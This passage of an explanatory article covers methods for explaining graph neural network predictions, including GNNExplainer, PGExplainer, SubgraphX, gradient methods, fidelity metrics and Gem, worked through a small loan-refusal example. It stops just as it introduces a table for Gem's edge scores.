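# Explaining graph neural network predictions: causal methods and fairness checks

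## What a graph neural network computes and what there is to explain

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and predicts something about a node, an edge or the whole graph. A graph is a set of objects (the nodes) and the links between them (the edges). For example, the nodes and edges are atoms and chemical bonds in a molecule, or accounts and transfers in a payment network. A GNN uses these links directly in its computation, whereas methods that take each case as a separate row in a table discard them.

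A trained GNN outputs only a label or a score. If a lender's model gives a company a poor rating, the rating does not show which of the company's trading partners pulled it down, or whether the partners mattered. Since 2019 researchers have developed many methods for recovering that information. Some highlight the parts of the graph that most influenced the prediction. Researchers present others as finding its causes, which is a stronger claim and harder to check.

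Explanations are needed most where a prediction affects somebody, as in credit. *DefaultGNN* (2026) predicted company defaults from records of which firms buy from which. The scores were tested with Techfin Ratings, a licensed rating agency, on 1,166,927 companies and 197,397 sole proprietors. In simulated approval decisions, adding these scores to the agency's existing model let a lender approve more firms without raising the portfolio's risk. Small firms, whose ordinary financial records are sparse, gained the most.

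Weixin Pay, the Chinese payment service known abroad as WeChat Pay, already uses graph models in production. *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (2026) describes a system that scores a million users in 2.78 seconds and ranks them by credit risk. *Grad* (2025) covers fraud detection on the same service, where blacklists and fixed rules block some users and a graph model then checks the rest. In an online test, the paper's new model reached an AUC of 93.31, compared with 80.30 for the better of the two models already in service. An AUC of 50 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 means every fraudster is ranked above every honest user.

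GNNs are also used in science. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) notes that the same basic computation predicts whether a molecule inhibits bacterial growth and forecasts global weather about as well as conventional numerical systems.

A GNN is not always the best tool. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) found that, on a graph of over 31 million nodes, GNNs alone offered little improvement over a strong table-based model. The best results came from a hybrid that fed the GNN's summary of each customer into the table-based model. In a hybrid like this, or in the Techfin test, explaining the GNN accounts for only part of the final score.

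### One round of message passing

A graph $G = (V, E)$ consists of a set of nodes $V$ and a set of edges $E$. Each node $v$ has a list of numerical features $x_v$, such as an income or the age of an account. An edge between $u$ and $v$ may also have features $e_{uv}$, such as the size of a transfer. The neighbours $N(v)$ of a node $v$ are the nodes that share an edge with it. Software usually stores the edges as an adjacency matrix $A$, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise.

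Almost all GNNs work by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight existing models were instances of this one scheme. Every node holds a state $h_v$, a vector that starts out equal to the node's features. One layer of the network then updates all the states in three steps:

$$m_{u \to v} = \mathrm{MSG}(h_u, h_v, e_{uv})$$

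$$m_v = \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{\, m_{u \to v} : u \in N(v) \,\}\big)$$

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{UPDATE}(h_v, m_v)$$

The first line computes a message from each neighbour. The second aggregates the messages into one, and the third merges the result with the node's current representation. Training adjusts the weights inside these functions. Every node uses the same functions, so one trained model can run on graphs of any size. The aggregation step must give the same result whatever the order of the neighbours, because a graph does not order them. Sums, averages and maxima meet that condition.

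### A loan decision as a worked example

A hypothetical lender uses a model that looks only at an applicant's connections. Applicant $v$ is linked to three people, $a$, $b$ and $c$, perhaps because they have done business together. Each has one feature, a repayment record, which is 1 if the person repaid earlier loans and 0 if not. The record is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ and $c$.

The model has a single layer. The message from each neighbour is simply that neighbour's record, the aggregation is the mean, and the update replaces the applicant's state with that mean. The score is therefore

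$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{1 + 0 + 0}{3} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The lender grants a loan if the score is at least 1/2, so it refuses $v$. The calculation used none of $v$'s own features. Real models have many more parameters and usually use the applicant's features too, but this one is small enough that we can check any proposed explanation by hand.

### Sum, degree-normalised average and attention

Most well-known types of GNN differ in how they weight and combine a node's neighbours. This determines what happens when someone deletes an edge, and many explanation methods work by deleting edges.

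The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, adds the neighbours up:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{MLP}\Big( (1 + \epsilon)\, h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u \Big)$$

The MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and the number $\epsilon$ sets how much the node's own state counts. Xu and colleagues proved that a sum, with suitable functions around it, can preserve the collection of neighbour states, including how often each one occurs. A mean preserves only the proportions, and a maximum ignores repetition. Suppose a second applicant has six contacts, two with good records and four with bad ones. The mean is 1/3, as for $v$, but the sum is 2 instead of 1.

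Whether $b$ is part of the reason for the refusal also depends on the aggregation, even though the graph and the records are identical. Under a sum, the edge from $b$ to the applicant contributes 0, so deleting it changes nothing. Under a mean, the same edge lowers the score, because $b$ adds nothing to the total but still counts in the denominator.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, uses an average that depends on how many links each node has. For a single node, its layer amounts to

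$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big( \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \, \tilde d_v}} \, W h_u \Big),$$

where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $\tilde d_u$ is the number of neighbours of $u$ plus one (the extra one is there because every node also counts as its own neighbour). In the loan graph $\tilde d_v$ is 4. If $a$ has no other contacts, $\tilde d_a$ is 2 and the record of $a$ gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.35. If $a$ has 99 contacts, the weight falls to $1/\sqrt{400}$, which is 0.05. A well-connected friend therefore counts for less. Deleting the edge to $b$ also has a side effect: it lowers $\tilde d_v$ from 4 to 3 and so raises the weights of $a$ and $c$.

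The graph attention network (GAT), from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, learns the weights from the features of the two nodes:

$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(s_{vu})}{\sum_{k \in N(v)} \exp(s_{vk})}, \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big( \sum_{u \in N(v)} \alpha_{vu} W h_u \Big)$$

Here $s_{vu}$ is a relevance score that a small learned function computes from the states of $v$ and $u$. The fraction turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. (In the original design a node also attends to itself, which the formula leaves out.) If the relevance scores are equal, each of the three contacts gets a weight of 1/3, and the loan score stays at 1/3. If the function scores $a$ higher than the other two by $\ln 4$, the weights become 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, the loan score rises to 2/3, and $v$ gets the loan. Since the weights add up to 1, removing one neighbour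 again increases the weights of the others.

Veličković and colleagues suggested that the attention weights might help with interpretation, but Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, gave reasons to doubt that the weights explain predictions on their own. An edge has the same attention weight whichever node's prediction is being explained, although it may be essential for one node's label and irrelevant to another's. In a network with several layers, it is also unclear which layer's weight to use, because a direct neighbour can also be a neighbour's neighbour when the graph contains loops.

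### What can influence a prediction

With one layer, a node's state depends on its direct neighbours. With two layers, it also depends on their neighbours, whose information reached the direct neighbours in the previous round, and with $L$ layers it depends on everything within $L$ steps. This part of the graph is the node's computation graph. In the loan example, it consists of $v$, its three contacts and the three edges connecting them to $v$. As Ying and colleagues observed, the computation graph and its features contain all the information the GNN uses for that node, so an explanation never needs to include anything outside them.

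This narrows the search, but it is still hard. If everyone has ten contacts, three layers can take in up to 910 other people. Even a computation graph with 20 edges has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, subsets of edges, and any of them could in principle be the explanation. Checking every subset quickly becomes impossible as graphs grow, so most methods use approximations.

The extent of the computation graph also depends on the task. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, describe these common ones:

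- **Node classification** assigns a label to a single node, for example whether an account in a transaction network is fraudulent. A classifier reads the node's final state.
- **Link prediction** estimates whether an edge exists or should exist between two nodes, as in recommending friends. The model combines the final states of both nodes, so both of their neighbourhoods matter.
- **Graph classification** assigns a label to a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. An extra step, the readout, pools all the node states into one vector, often by summing or averaging them.

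For graph classification, the computation graph is normally the entire graph, as *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2021) points out. An explanation may consist of several separate pieces, since the readout collects information from the whole graph.

### Why a list of features is not enough

Explanations of models that work on tables often list each feature, such as income or age, with a weight for how much it counted. In the loan example, this list would be empty, because the model ignores the applicant's own features and bases the refusal entirely on the applicant's neighbors in the graph.

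Extending the list to the neighbours' features would help somewhat here, but in many problems the reason lies in how the nodes are connected. Ethanol and dimethyl ether contain the same atoms (two carbons, six hydrogens and one oxygen) and differ only in their bonds, so no weighting of atom types can separate them. Some test datasets remove all information from the features. In one that Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, every node has identical features and a graph's label depends on whether it contains a five-node "house" or a five-node ring, so a list of features cannot explain the label.

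Edges can also matter jointly. Ying and colleagues mention tasks in which an edge is important only if another path completes a cycle with it. Adding up separate edge weights misses this, because neither the edge nor the path matters without the other.

### The forms an explanation can take

The most common form of explanation is an explanation subgraph, a small set of edges, nodes or features identified by a method as the reason for a prediction. For the refusal of $v$, a plausible explanation is the pair of edges leading to $b$ and $c$.

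Many methods find a subgraph using an edge mask, which gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to keep. A mask for the refusal might assign 0.1 to the edge from $a$ and 0.9 to each of the other two, and a cut-off at 0.5 then yields the subgraph. Fractional weights are convenient because a computer can adjust them gradually. However, Yuan and colleagues warn that they can introduce evidence that was not in the input, since the real data given to the model contained no fractional friendships. Masks that allow only 0 and 1 avoid this problem but are harder to optimise. The same idea applied to features gives feature weights, and methods such as GNNExplainer, introduced by Ying and colleagues, return both a subgraph and a small set of features.

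These are all instance-level explanations, which each concern one case. A model-level explanation describes how the model treats a whole class, such as labeling molecules as mutagenic when they contain a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms). When Yuan and colleagues wrote their survey, they found only one model-level method, XGNN, which generates a graph pattern that the model assigns strongly to a given class. A general rule spares experts from inspecting cases one at a time, but a generated pattern may not correspond to anything that exists. Ying and colleagues took an intermediate approach and merged the explanations of many cases into a typical one, or prototype.

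Explanation methods also differ in when they are applied. A post-hoc explainer examines a finished model. Some post-hoc methods only need to run the model on altered graphs, while others need its gradients or internal states, which an outsider may not have. A self-explaining GNN first selects a subgraph and then predicts from that subgraph alone, so the subgraph serves as the explanation. The developer must design the model this way from the start, so this approach can't explain a model already in use.

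### Two ways to score an explanation

One way to evaluate an explainer is to build a dataset where the right answer is known in advance. For BA-Shapes, Ying and colleagues generated a random network of 300 nodes, attached 80 five-node houses to it and added some random edges as noise. A node's label depends on whether it is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside any house, so the explanation of a label should be the house. Ying and colleagues treated the edges of the house as the correct answers and checked whether the explainer gave them higher weights than the other edges. For real molecules, chemistry can provide a rough substitute, since chemists know that carbon rings and nitro groups can make a molecule mutagenic. In both cases, the expected answer is what the model ought to have used. Yuan and colleagues call it an approximation because a GNN may have learned something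 else.

Most real datasets have no known answer. The usual substitute is fidelity, which measures how the model's output changes when one alters the input according to the explanation. Let $f(G_i)_{y_i}$ be the probability that the model assigns to its own predicted class $y_i$ for case $i$, and let $S_i$ be the explanation subgraph. Over $N$ cases, the two standard scores are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{y_i} \big)$$

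$$\mathrm{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(S_i)_{y_i} \big)$$

Fid+ measures how much the probability drops when the named part is removed. A high value is good, because removing an important part should lower the probability. Fid− measures how much the probability drops when only the named part is kept. A low value is good, because the probability should hardly drop if that part is enough to support the prediction. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) therefore treats Fid+ as a measure of necessity and Fid− as a measure of sufficiency. Both scores also have an accuracy version, which counts changed predictions instead of measuring changes in probability.

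The loan example shows how this works. Take 1 minus the score as the model's probability of refusal, which is 2/3 for $v$.

| Edges named as the reason for refusal | Score without them | Fid+ | Score with only them | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | −1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| $b$ | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | −1/3 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | −1/3 |

Naming $b$ and $c$ together does best, and naming $a$, the contact with the good record, does worst on both measures. The negative values are correct, because the model can give refusal a higher probability on part of the graph than on the full graph, as it does when only $b$ and $c$ are left. The row for $b$ also shows how the two versions can differ. Removing that edge changes the probability by only 1/6, but this is just enough to reach the threshold and turn the refusal into a loan, so the accuracy version of Fid+ gives it the maximum score.

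Fidelity scores are hard to interpret on their own. An explanation that includes the entire graph gets a perfect Fid− of 0 without explaining anything, so Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing methods at equal sparsity, the share of the input that the explanation leaves out. A random baseline also helps, because random scores differ between datasets. In their experiments at a sparsity of 0.7, randomly chosen parts scored a Fid+ of 0.49 on the dataset of houses and rings but only 0.09 on graphs made from sentences. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) analyses a deeper problem, which is that a graph with pieces missing may look unlike anything in the model's training data.

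The formulas also vary between papers. *GInX-Eval* (2023) lists versions that use absolute differences and replace the predicted label with the true one. If the loan example used absolute differences, naming $a$ would give a Fid+ of 1/3 and naming $b$ would give 1/6, so the applicant's one reliable contact would look like a better reason for the refusal than a contact who never repaid.

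## Explanations that pick out the most important part of the graph

Fidelity measures the quality of a proposed explanation, but finding a good one requires searching an enormous number of subgraphs. The best-known explainers differ mainly in how they narrow this search. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX appeared between 2019 and 2021, and gradient methods are older. All of them score parts of the graph by importance. Developers of causal methods usually present their work as a remedy for what these scores miss.

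### GNNExplainer

Ying and colleagues define the best explanation with a quantity from information theory. Let $Y$ be the model's prediction, with a probability for each class, and let $G_S$ and $X_S$ be a candidate subgraph and its node features. The aim is to find

$$\max_{G_S} \; MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S).$$

The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the model's output is, and it is 0 when one class gets all the probability. The mutual information $MI$ is how much the subgraph reduces that uncertainty. Because the trained model is fixed, $H(Y)$ is constant, so the task is to find a small subgraph on which the model is as certain as possible.

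Certainty alone is not quite the right target, as the loan example shows. With only the edge to $a$, the score is 1 and the model is certain to grant the loan. With only the edge to $b$, the score is 0 and the model is certain to refuse. The entropy is 0 in both cases, although only the second subgraph supports the refusal. The version that Ying and colleagues run in practice replaces the entropy with a loss that depends only on the probability of the label in question, here "refuse". It works as follows:

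1. The software places an edge mask with adjustable weights over the computation graph.
2. The software multiplies the adjacency matrix by the mask, runs the unchanged model on the weighted graph and computes the loss.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the mask to lower the loss, usually for 100 to 300 rounds.
4. A cut-off removes the edges with low weights, and the rest is the explanation.

He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, give the objective in the form that most software uses. Written for a single label $y$, it is

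$$\min_{\Omega} \; -\log P(y \mid A_c \odot \Omega, X_c) \; + \; \alpha \sum_{i,j} \omega_{ij} \; + \; \beta H(\Omega),$$

where $A_c$ and $X_c$ are the adjacency matrix and features of the computation graph, and $\omega_{ij}$ are the weights in the mask $\Omega$. The second term is a size penalty. Without it the mask could keep every harmless edge. The third term, the entropy penalty, is the average of $-\omega \log \omega - (1-\omega)\log(1-\omega)$ over the edges. It is largest at a weight of 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1, so it pushes each edge towards a clear yes or no.

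In the loan example, a masked mean gives the score $\omega_a / (\omega_a + \omega_b + \omega_c)$. If all three weights start at 0.5, the score is still 1/3 and the loss is $-\ln(2/3)$, or about 0.41. The mask from the previous section, with 0.1 for $a$ and 0.9 for $b$ and $c$, lowers both the score and the loss to about 0.05. It also cuts the entropy penalty by about half.

The final cut-off matters because it depends on an explanation size chosen in advance. Ying and colleagues used the highest cut-off that left an explanation of that size, then kept the connected piece around the node. They set the size to 10 on real data and to the size of the planted answer on synthetic data. On synthetic data, they reported accuracy on average 17.1% better than the gradient and attention methods they compared. In those tests the explainer was given the right size, which a user with a real case has to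 guess.

He, Rafiey and colleagues proved that, for a simple one-layer model, GNNExplainer's mask keeps exactly the edges whose gradient is positive, meaning that more weight on the edge would make the prediction more likely. They then trained such a model to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours, using graphs of 2,000 nodes in which 10 were red, 10 blue and the rest grey. For a node that the model labelled red, GNNExplainer gave both blue and grey neighbours a weight near 0. Blue neighbours are evidence against the label and grey ones are irrelevant, but the gradient lowers the weights of the blue edges and the size penalty lowers those of the grey ones. A rejected applicant would want to know which contacts counted in their favour and which made no difference. Running GNNExplainer again with the opposite label recovers the opposing edges.

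The proof requires an edge's gradient to keep the same sign at every weight between 0 and 1. He, Rafiey and colleagues found that this held for most edges in node classification, but that almost all gradients changed sign in graph classification.

### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer starts afresh for every case. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead trained one small network to produce the masks for all cases. To explain node $v$, this network takes the GNN's final states $z$ for the two ends of an edge and for $v$ itself, and computes

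$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j; z_v]).$$

Here $\omega_{ij}$ can be any number, and a higher value makes the edge more likely to stay in the explanation. During training, the software draws random, nearly binary masks from these probabilities and runs the GNN on the masked graphs. It adjusts the small network until the predictions on the masked graphs resemble the original ones. Explaining a new case then takes only one pass through the trained network.

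Luo and colleagues reported that PGExplainer produced explanations up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, and that these were up to 24.7% more accurate on graph classification. For one mutagenic molecule, GNNExplainer picked out the carbon rings and part of a nitro group, while PGExplainer picked out both nitro groups. PGExplainer's explanation is more informative about the class because carbon rings are also common in harmless molecules.

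Because the method scores each edge independently, it cannot express "either $b$ or $c$", for example. If $b$ and $c$ have the same final state, their edges always get the same score, so a cut-off keeps both or neither.

### SubgraphX

High-scoring edges may be scattered across the graph, and scoring parts separately doesn't capture how they work together. In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed SubgraphX, which scores whole connected subgraphs. It explores them with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique also used in programs that play Go. The search starts from the full graph and removes one node at a time until the remainder is small enough. It returns more often to removals that have led to high scores, but also tries some that it has rarely visited.

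The score is a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The candidate subgraph $G_i$ counts as one player and each surrounding node as another, and together they form the set $P$. The winnings $f$ are the probability that the model gives to its predicted class. The score is

$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P| - |S| - 1)!}{|P|!} \big( f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S) \big).$$

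The last bracket is how much the subgraph raises the probability when it joins a group $S$ of other players. The fraction weights the groups so that every order in which the players could join counts equally. An exact calculation took more than ten hours on small molecules. Yuan and colleagues cut this to 77.8 seconds per molecule by ignoring nodes too far away to interact with the subgraph and by sampling 100 groups instead of trying them all. SubgraphX scored a fidelity of 0.55 in that test, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer.

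The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four fairness axioms. Yuan and colleagues take this as a guarantee of correct explanations, but the axioms only govern how to divide the credit once $f(S)$ is fixed. Defining $f(S)$ requires a separate decision about what the model's output "without" a node means. SubgraphX leaves absent nodes in place and sets their features to zero, since deleting them could disturb the model. In the loan example, the records of $b$ and $c$ are already zero, so this changes nothing. Both get a Shapley value of 0 and $a$ gets −1/3, even though deleting the edge to $b$ would change the refusal to an approval.

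### Gradient methods

The simplest approach is to ask how quickly the output changes when one edge's weight moves slightly away from 1:

$$\mathrm{grad}(i,j) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega_{ij}}.$$

The probability that $v$ is refused is $1 - \omega_a/(\omega_a + \omega_b + \omega_c)$. Its gradient is −2/9 for the edge to $a$ and +1/9 for each of the edges to $b$ and $c$. The signs correctly separate the contact who helped from the two who hurt. Saliency, the oldest of these methods, conventionally uses the absolute size of the gradient, so it would rank $a$ first among the reasons for the refusal.

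Input×Gradient keeps the sign and multiplies each gradient by the input value. Integrated gradients deals with another weakness, which is that a gradient can be close to zero when the output has levelled off, even if the input was decisive. It averages the gradient along a path from an uninformative baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt.$$

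The choice of baseline has the same effect here as blanking does in SubgraphX. If the baseline repayment record is 0, $x_i - x'_i$ is 0 for $b$ and $c$, so their records get no importance.

Yuan and colleagues timed GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX on molecules with about 25 atoms. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) timed the gradient methods on other tasks, so the timings in the table are only roughly comparable.

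| Method | Access to the model | Work for each case | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Gradients | Fits a new mask | 16.2 s |
| PGExplainer | Node states, and gradients during training | One pass through a trained network | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training |
| SubgraphX | Inputs and outputs only | Runs the model on many altered graphs | 77.8 s |
| Input×Gradient | Gradients | One backward pass | Up to 0.03 s |
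| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Gradients at many points on a path | 0.3 to 1.3 s |

At these speeds, training PGExplainer saves time overall once there are at least 23 molecules to explain. An outside auditor who can only submit graphs and see the predictions could use SubgraphX but none of the other methods.

### One refusal with several explanations

In the loan example, keeping the edge to $b$ alone, the edge to $c$ alone, or both edges preserves the refusal. The score and the GNNExplainer loss are 0 in each case. GNNExplainer's size penalty favours a single edge, but nothing in the objective favours $b$ over $c$, so the mask's random starting values can determine which edge is chosen. An applicant who reads that $b$ was the reason may conclude that $c$ was harmless, although deleting the edge to $c$ would also have produced a loan.

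In the previous section, Fid+ was clearly better when the explanation named both edges, but GNNExplainer's objective has no term like Fid+. It measures only whether the selected part can support the prediction.

The standard test datasets have the same problem. On the task with five-node houses, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle inside the house leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. An explainer that returns only the triangle scores lower against the planted answer, even though the model may use only the triangle. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists such redundant evidence among the pitfalls of testing explainers against known answers. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a model may have learned one of several valid reasons for a label, or a different one altogether.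 Some of the early accuracy figures for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer come from this house dataset, so they partly measure agreement with the dataset's designer.

### How these methods fare now

Each early paper reported a clear improvement over its predecessors, but later comparisons have not shown which method is best. He, Rafiey and colleagues describe the state of the art as unclear and note that simple gradient maps often beat more elaborate methods. Ying and colleagues expected otherwise in 2019. They considered gradients unsuitable for graphs because an edge is either present or absent, while a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change.

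The benchmark that Nerini and colleagues published in July 2026 strengthens the case for gradients. It covers eight explainers and about two million explanations. The ten tasks come from five datasets, each used once for predictions about nodes and once for predictions about edges. Three of the datasets involve classification and two involve regression, where the model predicts a number. None of the tasks concerns whole graphs, so the results do not cover molecules. The benchmark has four measures:

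- **Pertinence** removes edges in the order that the explainer ranks them and compares the effect with random orders. It is the share of steps at which the explainer's order lowers the output more, so 0.5 is roughly what guessing would achieve.
- **Effective compactness** is the number of removals needed to change the prediction, up to a limit of 100. Lower is better.
- **Stability** measures how similar the explanations are when the explainer runs twice on the same case.
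- **Time** is the number of seconds per explanation.

For node features, the first two measures replace values with those of a contrasting case instead of removing anything. The table shows pertinence for edges.

| Explainer | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
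| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Deconvolution | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Guided backpropagation and deconvolution are gradient variants that suppress negative signals. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the layers to divide the output among the inputs, and GraphMask learns which messages the model does not need. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as the default because integrated gradients performs very little better and takes up to a hundred times as long to compute. They advise against using GraphMask at all. GNNExplainer did much better on features than on edges, with a pertinence of 0.90 in node classification, but its explanations varied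 slightly from run to run.

Nerini and colleagues attribute the weak results of GNNExplainer and GraphMask to a lack of access to the model's internals. This cannot explain GNNExplainer's results, because it computes gradients through the model in every round. A more likely reason is that pertinence depends on the order of the edges, while the entropy penalty pushes all the weights towards 0 or 1, which erases most of that order. He, Rafiey and colleagues similarly suggest that GNNExplainer does worse than plain gradients on some real data because it ignores the size of the gradients. The pertinence measure also counts ties with a random order as failures, so a score below 0.5 does not prove that an explainer is worse than chance.

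PGExplainer and SubgraphX are missing from the benchmark. Nerini and colleagues required every method to handle both node and edge tasks, to cover classification and regression, and to score features as well as edges. PGExplainer fails the last requirement because it explains only the graph's structure. Nerini and colleagues also required an explicit open-source licence because they wanted methods fit for industrial use. The exclusions are therefore not evidence about the methods' quality, and Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria bias the selection against methods designed for graphs. Their own software is proprietary, which makes the results hard for outsiders to reproduce.

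*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent comparison for whole graphs. It subtracts Fid− from Fid+ and reports the result as a percentage. On a large set of molecules labelled for mutagenicity, with a GIN as the model, GNNExplainer scored 5.5, PGExplainer 7.8, the more recent search method EiG-Search 55.6, and the paper's own new method 78.6. The gaps were similar on most of the ten datasets. Chen and colleagues had an incentive to tune their own method well, but they did not develop EiG-Search, which also beat the two older methods on nearly every dataset. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are still common points of comparison, but there is little reason to choose either for a new project.

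### Whether importance is only association

In *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection. They argue that gradient and mask scores measure associations between edges and predictions, so they can't distinguish edges that cause a prediction from edges that merely occur alongside the cause.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a molecule that a GIN classifies as mutagenic. A gradient method ranks a nitrogen–carbon bond first. They say this bond is often found next to a nitro group, so it correlates with mutagenicity without causing it. When they gave the model only this bond, it predicted "mutagenic" with probability 0.31. Adding a carbon–carbon bond, also from the gradient method's list, raised the probability only to 0.35. One nitrogen–oxygen bond from the nitro group gave 0.72 by itself, and two gave 0.95.

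The example shows that the gradient method made a poor selection if the goal is a small subgraph that supports the prediction, but not that the method measured an association. An association is a pattern observed across many cases without changing anything. A gradient describes how one model responds to a small change in one edge while everything else stays the same. Masking goes further by altering the graph and running the model again. Both are interventions on the model's input, even if fractional weights make them artificial.

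The formula that Wang and colleagues use for the causal effect of a subgraph $G_K$ on the prediction $\hat{y}$ supports this reading:

$$A(G_K \mid \hat{y}) = I(do(G_K); \hat{y}) - I(do(\emptyset); \hat{y}).$$

Here $do(G_K)$ means setting the model's input to $G_K$, and $I$ is mutual information. The second term, for an empty input, is the same for every candidate subgraph, so the subgraph with the largest causal effect is the one with the most mutual information. GNNExplainer searches for this subgraph.

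Among the older methods, GNNExplainer tests a weighted graph and then applies a cut-off, so it never runs the model on the subgraph it reports. Its objective measures how well a whole mask supports the prediction, but not what each edge adds to the others. A gradient scores each edge, but only for a small change to that edge with the rest of the molecule in place. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for a confident prediction, the gradients for both can be tiny.

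The criticism also confuses whether the nitrogen–carbon bond makes a molecule mutagenic, which depends on chemistry, with whether the bond affects the GIN's prediction, which depends on the model's weights. If the model had learned to rely on that bond, a faithful explanation would have to include it, even if it were misleading as chemistry. Intervening on the model's input cannot show whether the bond makes a molecule mutagenic.

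Wang and colleagues also concede that their tests run the model on fragments unlike the molecules it was trained on, which can make the measured effects unreliable. Their contribution is to measure a separate effect for each edge. The method builds the explanation one edge at a time and scores each new edge by how much it changes the prediction, given the edges already chosen.

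## Cause as the effect of removing an edge

If importance scores only measure association, as Wang and colleagues argue, the obvious remedy is to change one part of the graph, run the model again and compare the outputs. Several explainers published since 2021 define a cause this way. Gem, the earliest, deletes one edge at a time, and its successors try to account for edges that affect the output jointly. The results of these explainers also depend on how the software "removes" an edge, which most papers don't state.

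### The causal effect of one edge

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever would normally have determined it. Here the variable is the model's input, and $do(G)$ again means running the model on the graph $G$. The individual causal effect of an edge $e$ is the difference between the model's outputs with and without it:

$$\mathrm{ICE}(e) = f(do(G)) - f(do(G \setminus e))$$

If $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, this is Fid+ for a single edge and a single case. In the loan example, the effect on the probability of refusal is therefore 1/6 for each of the edges to $b$ and $c$ and −1/3 for the edge to $a$.

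Outside computing, nobody can observe an individual effect directly. A patient either takes a drug or does not, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. With a trained model, software can compute both outcomes by running the model on the graph with and without the edge, holding everything else fixed. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) similarly treats feature attribution as a causal problem about the function that turns a model's inputs into its output. Effects measured this way are changes in the model's output, and they do not establish whether knowing $b$ makes $v$ less likely to repay.

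### Gem and Granger causality

Wanyu Lin, Hao Lan and Baochun Li introduced Gem in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*. They based it on Granger causality, a concept from economics. A variable $x$ Granger-causes $y$ if all the available information predicts $y$ better than the same information without $x$. For example, an economist might test whether past oil prices improve a forecast of inflation that already uses all the other available information.

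*CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) was a forerunner of Gem for models that do not use graphs. It removed each input feature in turn, recorded how much the model's error grew, and trained a second model to predict these changes. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), this takes $N(D+1)$ runs of the original model for $N$ training examples with $D$ features each, because each example needs one run on the full input and one for each removed feature.

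Gem does the same with edges. Its score for an edge is the change in the model's loss when that edge disappears from the computation graph $G^c$:

$$\Delta_e = \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(G^c \setminus e)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(G^c)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss function used to train the GNN, usually the negative log of the probability that the model gives the correct label. A positive score means that the edge helped the model predict the label. The table applies this score to the applicant $v$, with refusal as the label.

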